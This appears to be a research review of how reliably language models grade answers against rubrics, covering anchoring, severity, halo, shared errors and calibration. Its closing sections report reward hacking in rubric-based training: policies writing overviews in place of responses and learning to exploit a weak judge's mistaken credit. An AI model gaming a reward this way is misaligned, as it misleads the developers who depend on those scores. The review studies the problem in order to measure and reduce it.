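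A judge that grades a revised draft may also receive the mark for the previous one. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether that mark affects the new grade. Eight judges scored 20 fixed answers from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition, they saw only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, the prompt added that the answer was a revision. In the third, the prompt also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which was actually a random number below 4.

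The full note clearly lowered the average scores given by seven of the eight judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points and Llama 3.3 70B's by only 0.03. Scores for code reviews hardly changed, while those for summaries, stories and factual answers fell by about 0.3 points on average.

An earlier mark is normally some evidence of a piece of work's quality, and nobody told the judges that this one was random. A human examiner might look harder for faults after learning that the last draft had failed. But under the rubric, the judges were supposed to grade the answer in the prompt, and that answer hadn't changed. The experiment can't separate the effect of the mark from that of the attempt number, because both appeared together, and it doesn't show whether a high earlier mark would raise scores.

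The researchers also found that GPT-4.1 corrected fewer of an older classifier's errors when it saw the classifier's labels. They tested this on marketing messages that people had sorted into three classes. The classifier had mislabelled 222 of them, and GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6 percent of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3 percent when it did. On 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, adding a wrong label to the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 percent.

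Telling the judge to disregard the earlier result worked for the messages, where accuracy was 74.4 percent with or without the wrong label. It failed on a summary that GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 5, where the note lowered the score by 0.43 points without the instruction and 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. It is safer to leave earlier marks out of the prompt.

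### Verdicts predicted without the answer

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion, without the question or the answer. On medical criteria from HealthBench, its balanced accuracy (which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight) was 80 to 88 percent, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

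This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Nearly every explanation of why the sky is blue mentions scattering, and few explain why the sky isn't violet. Someone who had seen a handful of answers could predict most verdicts on those two criteria without reading another, even if the judge graded every answer correctly. The criteria that the judge marked as unmet also tended to be longer, which fits this explanation, since a longer criterion usually requires more. A better test would be to train the same classifier on physicians' verdicts and see whether the judge's were more predictable.

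Bagaria and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty could explain the result, so they also changed the answers. For each of 493 criteria, a model wrote one answer that met the criterion and one that violated it. The judge graded both answers correctly in 37.7 percent of pairs, compared with 25 percent expected from random guessing. It marked the criterion as met for 59 percent of the answers written to meet it and 40 percent of those written to violate it. Some answers may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers inspected the pairs by hand.

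Another experiment kept the answer the same and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict changed as expected in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for another's. This is weaker evidence of judge error than it appears, because in most of the remaining cases the judge marked both versions as unmet, which can be correct. For example, an answer that never mentions seeing a doctor fails both a criterion that requires advice to see one and a criterion that requires advice not to.

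The only judge in these experiments was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. On RubricEval, Pan and colleagues' test of single verdicts, it scored only 65 percent on the easier cases. Its failures are good evidence against using it as a judge, but little evidence of how stronger models would do.

### Overall scores and their parts

When a judge gives both criterion scores and an overall score, a statistician can check whether one follows from the other. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had judges compare answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then give an overall verdict. They fitted the equation

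overall score = b₀ + b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + b₃c₃ + b₄c₄ + b₅c₅ + remainder

Each c is a criterion score and each b is a weight estimated from the data. If a judge always averaged its five scores, the remainder would be zero. The researchers also tried an equation with squares and products of the scores, in case a judge combined them in a more complex way. The table gives the share of the variation in overall scores that the criterion scores did not explain.

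| Judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% | – |
| QwQ-32B | 60.0–60.6% | 51.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 87.4–90.5% | 70.8% |

Some of the unexplained variation is consistent with the judges' instructions. The judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion matters in the subject at hand, so conciseness could properly count for more in a chat reply than in a proof. An equation that uses the same weights for every question can't capture that adjustment, so it shows up as unexplained variation. The adjustment seems unlikely to account for 90 percent of the variation, but the experiment doesn't measure its share. The criterion scores also rose and fell together, which is a sign of a halo effect.

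A developer can avoid this problem by having a program calculate the overall score from the verdicts. The arithmetic then follows the rubric exactly, though the verdicts may still be wrong.

### Which criteria judges get wrong

Pan and colleagues compared single verdicts with reference labels and sorted the results by kind of criterion. Most of the judges had trouble with five kinds. The table shows accuracy on each of these, and the open models are Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss-120B.

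| Kind of criterion | Qwen3 | gpt-oss | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Keeping to a role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Meeting a quality requirement | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Staying on topic | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| Following a format | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| All criteria | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

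Four of these kinds of criteria lack a clear boundary between pass and fail, but format requirements are often precise, and the researchers suggest checking them with a program. On all these criteria, each judge's accuracy is mostly only a few points below its overall accuracy, so removing them wouldn't make a poor judge reliable. Some weaknesses are specific to one judge. For example, GPT-4o scored 61.3 percent on criteria about the order of items, while gpt-oss scored 94.7 percent.

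A panel of models produced the benchmark's labels, and two people who checked a sample of 160 agreed with 85 percent of them. A judge that matched those two people perfectly would therefore score only about 85 percent on the sample. The best judges already score close to that on the hard cases, so the benchmark can't show which of them is better.

### Newer judges

Newer models often do better on these tests, but not always. GPT-4o scored 56 percent on RubricEval's hard cases, while GPT-5.1 scored 72 percent and Gemini 3 Flash scored 80 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released more than a year after GPT-4o, also scored 56 percent, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 59 percent.

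The scale-reversal results are similarly mixed. GPT-4o-mini had the largest deficit on three of the five benchmarks, and GPT-5.4 had a smaller deficit than GPT-4o-mini on all five. But the OpenAI models' figures have wide margins of error, and Gemma 4, released in 2026, had the largest deficit on the other two benchmarks. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models also did worse than the smaller one on four benchmarks. Neither study included the judges that Han and Kim used, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

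Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models on rating sentences and on deciding whether answers were accurate. Prompt design rarely affected how often the models judged accuracy correctly, but a detailed prompt reduced their leniency by 28.9 percentage points. In the rating task, changing only the scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points. Developers who change the scale or the prompt should therefore recheck the judge's severity, even with reasoning models.

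### Remedies and their measured effect

Asking about one criterion at a time and requiring reasons before the verdict both improved accuracy on RubricEval. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 63.4 percent when it judged a whole checklist at once without giving reasons. It rose to 70.4 percent with reasons, 75.5 percent with one criterion at a time, and 82.2 percent with both. The benchmark may favour this method somewhat, because the models that produced its labels also judged criteria separately and gave reasons. On another set of answers, making both changes narrowed the gap between the harshest and most generous of three judges from 25 points to 12.

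For numbered scales, Kim and colleagues recommend scoring each answer in both directions and averaging, which doubles the amount of grading. This raised the correlation with human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, though by no more than 0.04. When the judges had to pick the better of two answers, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 comparisons, by at most 3.3 points. Part of that gain may arise only because averaging produces fewer ties.

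*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method that changes more of the process. First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist with score boundaries and rules for evidence. The developer then locks this version so that the judge doesn't interpret the rubric afresh for each answer. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present (0, 1 or 2) and cites passages as evidence. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules, for example that a quotation appears in the text. If a quality has three items and an answer scores 2, 1 and 0 on them, the answer earns half the available credit for that quality.

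The last step uses 200 answers that people have scored. A regression predicts the human score from the judge's scores for each quality, and a second adjustment matches the spread of these predictions to that of the human scores. If people rarely give the top mark, the adjusted judge rarely will either.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini. The middle column shows the results when the judge gave one direct score and the researchers applied the same statistical adjustment to it.

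| Material | Direct score | Direct score, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Summaries | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Descriptions of data | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |

The adjustment alone accounts for between a third and just over half of the improvement. Better use of the rubric doesn't explain all of the rest, because RULERS also gives the regression several scores per answer instead of one, which lets it learn how much the human raters cared about each quality. None of the comparisons tests RULERS without the regression, so they don't show how well the locked checklist and the evidence would work without human scores to learn from.

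Removing the evidence requirement lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.05, and removing the lock lowered it by 0.02 to 0.07. Each difference is within the margin of error, although agreement fell on all four kinds of material in both cases. All the judges dated from 2024. On the summaries, a simpler checklist method did slightly better than RULERS with both Llama models.

Checking quotations lets a reviewer go straight to the sentence the judge cited, even where the check adds little accuracy. The program can only confirm that the sentence is there, so someone still has to decide whether it meets the criterion.

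## Where do learned graders differ from human raters?

An LLM judge that reads every criterion carefully may still score more harshly than people do, or take a phrase literally where they would make allowances. Educational testers have long checked human raters for such habits. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the same checks to 12 language models.

### Severity

The audit covered 2,377 school essays. Of these, 977 were practice essays in Portuguese for ENEM, a Brazilian national exam graded on five competencies worth up to 200 points each. The other 1,400 were in English, and two trained raters had scored each one. Every judge scored every essay three times, except one that became unavailable before the English essays were scored. Sunkavalli set the hypotheses and tests before collecting any data, although no outside body recorded the date.

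On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them, a gap of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. But all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56, so a developer who chose a judge by correlation would see little difference between Llama (0.50) and Sonnet (0.53). The human scores came from online correction services that didn't identify the markers, so it is uncertain how far each judge was from a sound standard, though this doesn't affect the gap between the judges.

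On the four sets of English essays, the two trained raters' average scores differed by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the averages of the 11 remaining judges spanned 15 to 33 percent of it. Eleven graders tend to cover a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. All 11 judges gave lower average scores than the trained raters on every set.

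Severity depends on the task as well as the judge. Differences in overall severity explained 16.7 percent of the variance in scores on the Portuguese essays, but almost none in Lin's examination study. The judges in that study came from only two models and usually had an official answer. On the Arabic questions, Abdoli and colleagues found four of five judges more lenient than the human experts, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. Their rubrics contained many penalties, so leniency largely meant missing errors.

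A judge may also be harsher on some essays than others. On the Portuguese essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human scores for the weakest fifth and 216 below for the strongest. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because some essays with the highest human scores had been marked too generously. To avoid this artefact on the English essays, Sunkavalli sorted them by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. The judges' scores were still closer to the middle on two of the four sets. The third set didn't show this pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse.

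These results may not hold for judges that reason before scoring, because Sunkavalli limited replies to 100 tokens. The panel also had no OpenAI or Google models.

### New versions and repeated calls

The audit compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays. In every pair, the two models differed in severity by more than chance would explain.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
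|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Switching graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 would lower a school's average by 133 points even if its pupils' writing hadn't changed. Agreement with people also changed in four of the five cases, although Sunkavalli had predicted that only severity would shift. All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may account for part of the shifts.

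Calling the same judge several times doesn't correct its severity. A judge's score for an essay has four parts:

score = essay's quality + judge's severity + judge's view of this essay + variation between calls

Averaging *k* calls to the same judge divides the variance between repeated calls by *k* but does not reduce the other sources of variance. On the Portuguese essays, the variance was 1,877 between repeated calls, 4,048 from differences in severity, and 3,716 from differences in how judges scored particular prompts and essays. These figures imply that a single call typically differs from the average judge by about 98 points and the average of three calls by about 92, and that averaging more calls could not bring the difference below 88.

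Nine of the 12 judges met Sunkavalli's standard of consistency with one call per essay, and the other three needed two. But on three of the four English sets, even with three calls per essay, the best judge's scores were further from the trained raters' scores than the raters' scores were from each other. On one of these sets, with a 12-point range, the judge's typical error was 3.54 points and the raters' was 1.88.

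### Halo

When a judge scores five competencies in one call, its overall impression of the essay may affect all five scores. Sunkavalli measured this halo effect as the remaining correlation between a judge's scores for different competencies after controlling for the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of each competency.

When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same English essays on the same traits as trained people, the judges showed less halo. Their median was 0.19 on one set, where the two people had 0.36 and 0.47, and 0.37 on the other, where the people had 0.53 and 0.59. The planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with the judges averaging 0.26 on the Portuguese essays and trained people averaging 0.15 on two of the English sets, but the groups had used different rubrics on different essays.

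The second comparison is better matched, but Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved. The halo measure depends heavily on which scores are included. For the same people, it ranged from 0 to 0.26 with only human scores, and from 0.36 to 0.59 with the judges' scores added. Sunkavalli also acknowledges that a different first result might not have prompted the second check.

There is more direct evidence for a remedy, which is to score each competency in a separate call. When six inexpensive judges did this on the same essays, their median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and halo fell for five of the six judges.

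### Correcting a judge's severity

In the simplest correction, the developer compares the judge's scores with human scores on a small set of answers, then subtracts the judge's average difference from all its later scores. If the judge averages 150 points too low on the set, the developer adds 150 to every later score.

Sunkavalli tried this on Portuguese essays outside the calibration set. The table gives the judges' average error, which counts large errors more heavily.

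| Correction | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average difference, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Average difference, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average difference, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Straight-line adjustment, from 100 essays | 154 |

Most of the benefit came from the first 30 essays. Adding a constant doesn't change how a judge ranks essays, so it can't correct a judge that prefers the wrong ones. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of human scores did worse, at 178, because 100 essays were too few to fit it well.

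The remaining error matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 percent of all essays and wrongly passed 1 percent. After correction with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10 percent and wrongly passed 16 percent, for a total of 26 percent misclassified. Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the panel should make pass-or-fail decisions alone.

Scoring the same set of essays with the old and new judges can reveal a change of version. Twenty essays were enough to detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 percent of the time, but the 19-point shift between the Opus models took about 100. Calibrating each version separately removed the false 133-point drop, leaving an error of at most 13 points in 95 percent of simulations. A correction for one rubric may not suit another. When Sunkavalli replaced the five competencies with a single overall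 score, some judges' severity moved by as much as 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. These tests of remedies weren't part of the original plan.

### Errors that judges share

Developers often treat agreement among LLM judges as a sign that the judges are right. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues tested this assumption in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), using 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people rated each answer, as did five LLM judges: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Grok 4, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

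| Quality | Two judges | Judge and person | Two people | Judge and person, as a share of two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

Task quality covers requirements that a rater can verify, while the researchers class the other two qualities as subjective. On those two, judges agreed with one another about as much as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the human one. Verifiability may explain the better result on task quality, but this is less certain because the study included only one verifiable quality. The result also depends on the comparison used. If the researchers had compared each judge with the average of three people, the judges' correlation on task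 quality would have risen to 0.519, above the correlation between two people, simply because an average contains less random error.

Averaging the scores of a panel of judges cancels errors the judges make independently but keeps errors they share. To measure the benefit of a panel, the researchers compared its average score with the average score of two people, then compared a third person's score with the same two-person average. They expressed each correlation *r* as an angle, arccos |r|, where 0° means perfect correlation and 90° means no correlation.

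| Quality | One judge | Two judges | Five judges | Unlimited judges (projected) | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |

Two judges were enough to outperform one person on task quality. On the subjective qualities, the projected panel never matches one person. For hallucinations, though, it falls short by less than one degree, a gap too small to be sure of when projecting from five judges.

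On a second benchmark, which covers health advice, fine-tuning three open models on human ratings only slightly improved their agreement with people. The spread of the models' scores grew from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it, but their average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.129. The benchmark doesn't identify individual raters, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from disagreement among people.

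In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found that even two different types of grader share errors. A decision model picks from a fixed set of answers and gives a probability for each, without writing any reasoning. The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50 percent. On the Decider's most confident errors, they did so in 86.5 percent, against an expected 48 percent.

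More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated 95 percent of Jev's confident errors. However, an error here means a verdict that differs from the human label, and where several people had rated the answer, they disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors.

### When the rater and the rubric disagree

Some of these "errors" follow the rubric's text more closely than the human labels do. In one dataset of answers to general questions, the top level for factual accuracy is "entirely accurate". This was the human label for 50 of 120 answers, while Jev gave it to 12 of the 118 it scored.

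Jev and the three LLM judges rated two answers "partially accurate" that human raters scored higher. For each answer, two of three raters chose "entirely accurate" and the third chose "mostly accurate". One answer claimed that LED televisions use light-emitting diodes to create images, but in most of these sets the diodes only light a liquid-crystal panel from behind. The other claimed that an SD card doesn't need a power supply.

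By the rubric's wording, the two raters who chose the top level were mistaken. They may have missed the false claims or thought them unimportant, but even unimportant errors belong under "mostly accurate", which allows minor inaccuracies. The judges may also have been too harsh, since "partially accurate" is for significant inaccuracies and the claim about televisions would hardly mislead someone who wanted a rough explanation. The third rater's verdict arguably fits that answer best.

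In another case, the rubric was at fault. One criterion required a chatbot's reply to make good use of a given fact, but it had no rule for conversations without a fact, and three of the sampled conversations had none. All 18 replies in these conversations met the criterion according to the human labels, but Jev rejected 16 of them.

Human raters can also be stricter than the written criterion. In one case, graders were supposed to judge only whether a reply was understandable and ignore whether it was otherwise well formed. Two of three human raters still failed a reply that said, in effect, "I don't watch it but I don't really watch it". Jev and the LLM judges passed it because the speaker's meaning was clear enough.

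The raters also worked from each benchmark's original instructions, while the judges received versions by Rao and Callison-Burch. The researchers compared the two texts for only one of the seven datasets with graded levels. A rater who seems to break a rule may therefore have followed a different one, so a developer should check the original instructions before changing any labels. The right fix also depends on what the score is for. If people will rely on the answers as facts, the strict wording should stay and the labels should change. If the score is meant to predict what ordinary readers will accept, the wording needs to allow for small errors.

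### Knowledge that the rubric leaves out

Human raters may also know things that nobody wrote down. In one dataset of essays by pupils learning English, the grammar levels differ mainly in words such as "many" and "some". Across all traits, Jev gave the same level as the human label 13.4 percent of the time, while two trained raters agreed with each other 51.4 percent of the time. Raising every Jev score by one level increased its agreement with the human label to 50.4 percent, so its main error was scoring essays too low.

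Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had learned in training how many errors to expect from such pupils. They formed this explanation after seeing the errors, and one result counts against it. The Decider received the same text without sample essays, yet one version of it matched the labels 51.0 percent of the time, which the researchers can't explain.

Cultural knowledge seems to cause similar trouble. Abdoli and colleagues measured how far each judge's percentage score was from the human expert's.

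| Judge | Cultural questions | Linguistic questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2 points | 8.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | 9.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen Plus | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.4 | 10.6 |

All five judges differed more from the experts on cultural questions. The team attributes this to implicit criteria. In a rubric about Iraqi slang for banknotes, for example, a judge can check the answer's name for the red 25,000-dinar note against the one in the criterion. But an implicit criterion in the same rubric requires "authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing", which a judge can't check against the text.

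The explanation is plausible, but the team inferred it from the difference between the two types of question and didn't measure errors on implicit and explicit criteria separately. Only one expert graded each answer, so the study can't show how often two native speakers would have disagreed. The experts' standards evidently varied. Iraqi experts recorded cultural misattributions about 117 times as often per answer as Egyptian experts did, but they recorded invented facts only 1.7 times as often. The models may know less about Iraq, but part of the difference in misattributions probably comes from stricter grading.

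An LLM judge can match the human sense of natural language only if people agree on what sounds natural. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, Park and Han (2026) had three university students of Korean language and literature score 30 essays on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. School pupils wrote six of the essays, and older models such as GPT-4o wrote the rest. The study did not include an LLM judge.

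The models' essays averaged 71.8 points and the pupils' 53.4. Two criteria, spelling and formal register, accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling. The pupils did better on natural Korean phrasing and creative content, but the readers hardly agreed on either. One reader rated every model above the pupils on natural phrasing, and another rated the pupils above every model. The intraclass correlation for a single reader's scores was 0.605 on the total but 0.091 on natural phrasing and 0.185 on creative content.

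The choice of weights therefore affected the result. The rubric gives half its points to expression, while the official Korean framework it drew on gives expression 10 of 45 points. The readers had also helped write the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier batch came from models, and they guessed each new essay's source while scoring. With so few essays and such old models, the study is weak evidence of how well current models write, but it does show that human readers can also favour model writing under a particular rubric. If an LLM judge prefers model essays to pupils' essays, a developer should have people apply the same rubric before attributing the preference to the judge.

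### Length and a judge's own model family

Early language-model judges were reported to favour long answers and answers from their own model family. Rao and Callison-Burch trace both findings to a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, which also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences about as often as people agreed with one another.

Recent tests have found no preference among judge models for answers from their own model family. In the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, three models wrote the health answers, and two of them, Sarvam-M and Qwen3, belonged to families that also supplied judges. The researchers measured how far a judge rated its own family's answer above or below its average for all three answers to the question. They subtracted the same difference in the human ratings, so that a better answer would not look like favouritism, and compared the result with that of the other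 judges. The remaining effect was at most 0.035 standard deviations, which is consistent with chance.

Lin also found no family preference in the examination study. But these two tests cover only a few families, and in both the judges scored answers individually instead of choosing between two. Abdoli and colleagues avoided the problem by never letting a judge grade a model from its own company, so their results offer no evidence either way.

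The evidence on length is less direct. Lin's judges scored longer answers higher, apparently for covering more, but on the Arabic questions length could lower a score. Meta's Muse Spark often gave the right dialect term, then lost points for invented word origins and unrequested background. Under such a rubric, a correct answer can earn only a fixed number of points, while every extra claim risks another penalty. This guards against rewarding length only if the judge detects the errors, and four of the five judges were too lenient.

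Judges can recognise how detailed an answer is. On HelpSteer2, Jev and the LLM judges matched the human labels for verbosity with a weighted kappa of 0.58 to 0.69, compared with at most 0.33 for any other quality. A developer who wants concise answers can therefore make length a separate criterion. To check whether a judge also rewards length on other criteria, the developer could pad some answers with sentences that add nothing and see whether those scores rise.

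## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores?

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the policy usually writes several answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16, and a judge's verdicts determine the reward for each. The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Like the method that Bhattarai and colleagues used, it favours answers that score above their group's average. The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage:

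advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The table applies this to four explanations of why the sky is blue. The weights are the same as before, with the cause worth 4 points out of 10. In the last two columns, the judge wrongly gives answer D credit for the cause.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Reward after the error | Advantage after the error |
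|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete but too long | 0.9 | +1.41 | 0.9 | +1.63 |
| B: only the cause, with no false cause | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.82 |
| C: everything except the cause | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.82 |
| D: short, with no false cause | 0.3 | −1.41 | 0.7 | 0 |

The judge graded B correctly, but its error on D raised the group's average, so the policy now learns to avoid answers like B and no longer learns to avoid answers like D.

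### The case for training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* compares training on rubric scores with training on a single overall rating. GPT-4o used reference answers to write rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini did the same for about 20,000 science prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them against the rubrics. For the baseline, GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric.

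The researchers tried two ways of combining rubric criteria into a score. Explicit aggregation used a weighted sum, with weights of 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Implicit aggregation used a single rating from 1 to 10, given with the rubric in view. The implicit method did best overall, with relative improvements over the baseline of up to 31 percent on HealthBench and 7 percent on GPQA Diamond. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

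The winning method still produced one overall rating, so these results support telling the judge what a good answer contains more than they support collecting separate verdicts. In a second experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. All the rubric rows in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
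| Overall rating | 23.9% |
| Overall rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric from a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric from a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric from human experts | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer helped about as much as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating with a reference answer, but the difference was only 0.3 points. A rubric based on a reference answer added another 4 points, so turning the answer into criteria seems to help.

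Weighting the criteria by importance contributed little. In a separate set of runs, removing the importance labels raised the score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfall criteria left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 percent.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also graded the main HealthBench comparison, so some of the 31 percent gain may come from answers fitted to that model's grading. The gain on GPQA Diamond is smaller but more reliable, because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

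Rubrics can also improve training that doesn't compare answers with a group average. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes training on pairs of answers to instructions from real chatbot users. To write the checklists, the researchers had small models produce answers of varying quality, then had a large Qwen model list the ways an answer could fail. The dataset covers 130,000 instructions.

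The large model scored each answer on each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged 25 such scores. If a program could check an item, such as whether a word was present, the program's result counted as much as the model's score. The researchers kept the 40 percent of answer pairs whose scores differed most on at least one item. They then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

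The table compares this with three other ways of choosing the better answer. For the overall rating, the same large model also scored each answer 25 times, but without a checklist. Skywork is a reward model trained on preferences, and ArmoRM is the attribute reward model that scores 19 qualities.

| Benchmark | Before training | Overall rating | Skywork | ArmoRM | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
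| IFEval | 77.3 | 75.2 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 54.6 |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 28.8 | 44.8 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

Only the checklist improved all five scores. It did best on the first three benchmarks, which test whether an answer meets specific constraints. Skywork did better on the two general benchmarks, by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, so the paper's title is too broad. Comparing the checklist with the overall rating is more informative about checklists because both used the same judge. The programs don't explain the whole difference, since the checklist scored 73.8 on FollowBench without them.

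Skywork and ArmoRM were better than the checklist at predicting which of two answers people preferred on most parts of RewardBench, a test of reward models. For example, Skywork picked the preferred answer in 89.9 percent of the difficult chat comparisons, and the checklist did so in 80.7 percent. Yet training with either reward model made the policy worse at IFEval and FollowBench. Accuracy on preference data is therefore a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training.

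In early experiments with the checklist method, policies sometimes hacked the reward by writing an overview of the requested response instead of the response itself. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, with the highest possible weight, requiring the answer to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary information.

### When the judge gives credit too easily

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examines two causes of misleading rewards: a judge that misapplies the rubric and a rubric that leaves out something important. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the trained models' answers to 300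 test prompts in each domain.

To measure misplaced credit, the team looked at what had changed every 25 training steps. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but didn't at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

The rate covers only credit that the policy has gained since the previous check. If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 10 points in that time, and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 4 of those points, the rate is 40 percent.

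| Domain and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, gpt-oss-120B | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

A rising rate doesn't by itself show that the policy is getting worse, because the judge's mistakes make up a larger share of new credit as real improvements run out, even if the mistakes are no more frequent. The reward curves give clearer evidence. When the medical policy was trained with the weak judge, the panel's score for it rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36, while the weak judge's score kept rising. Training with the weak judge helped at first, but the policy later learned to exploit it.

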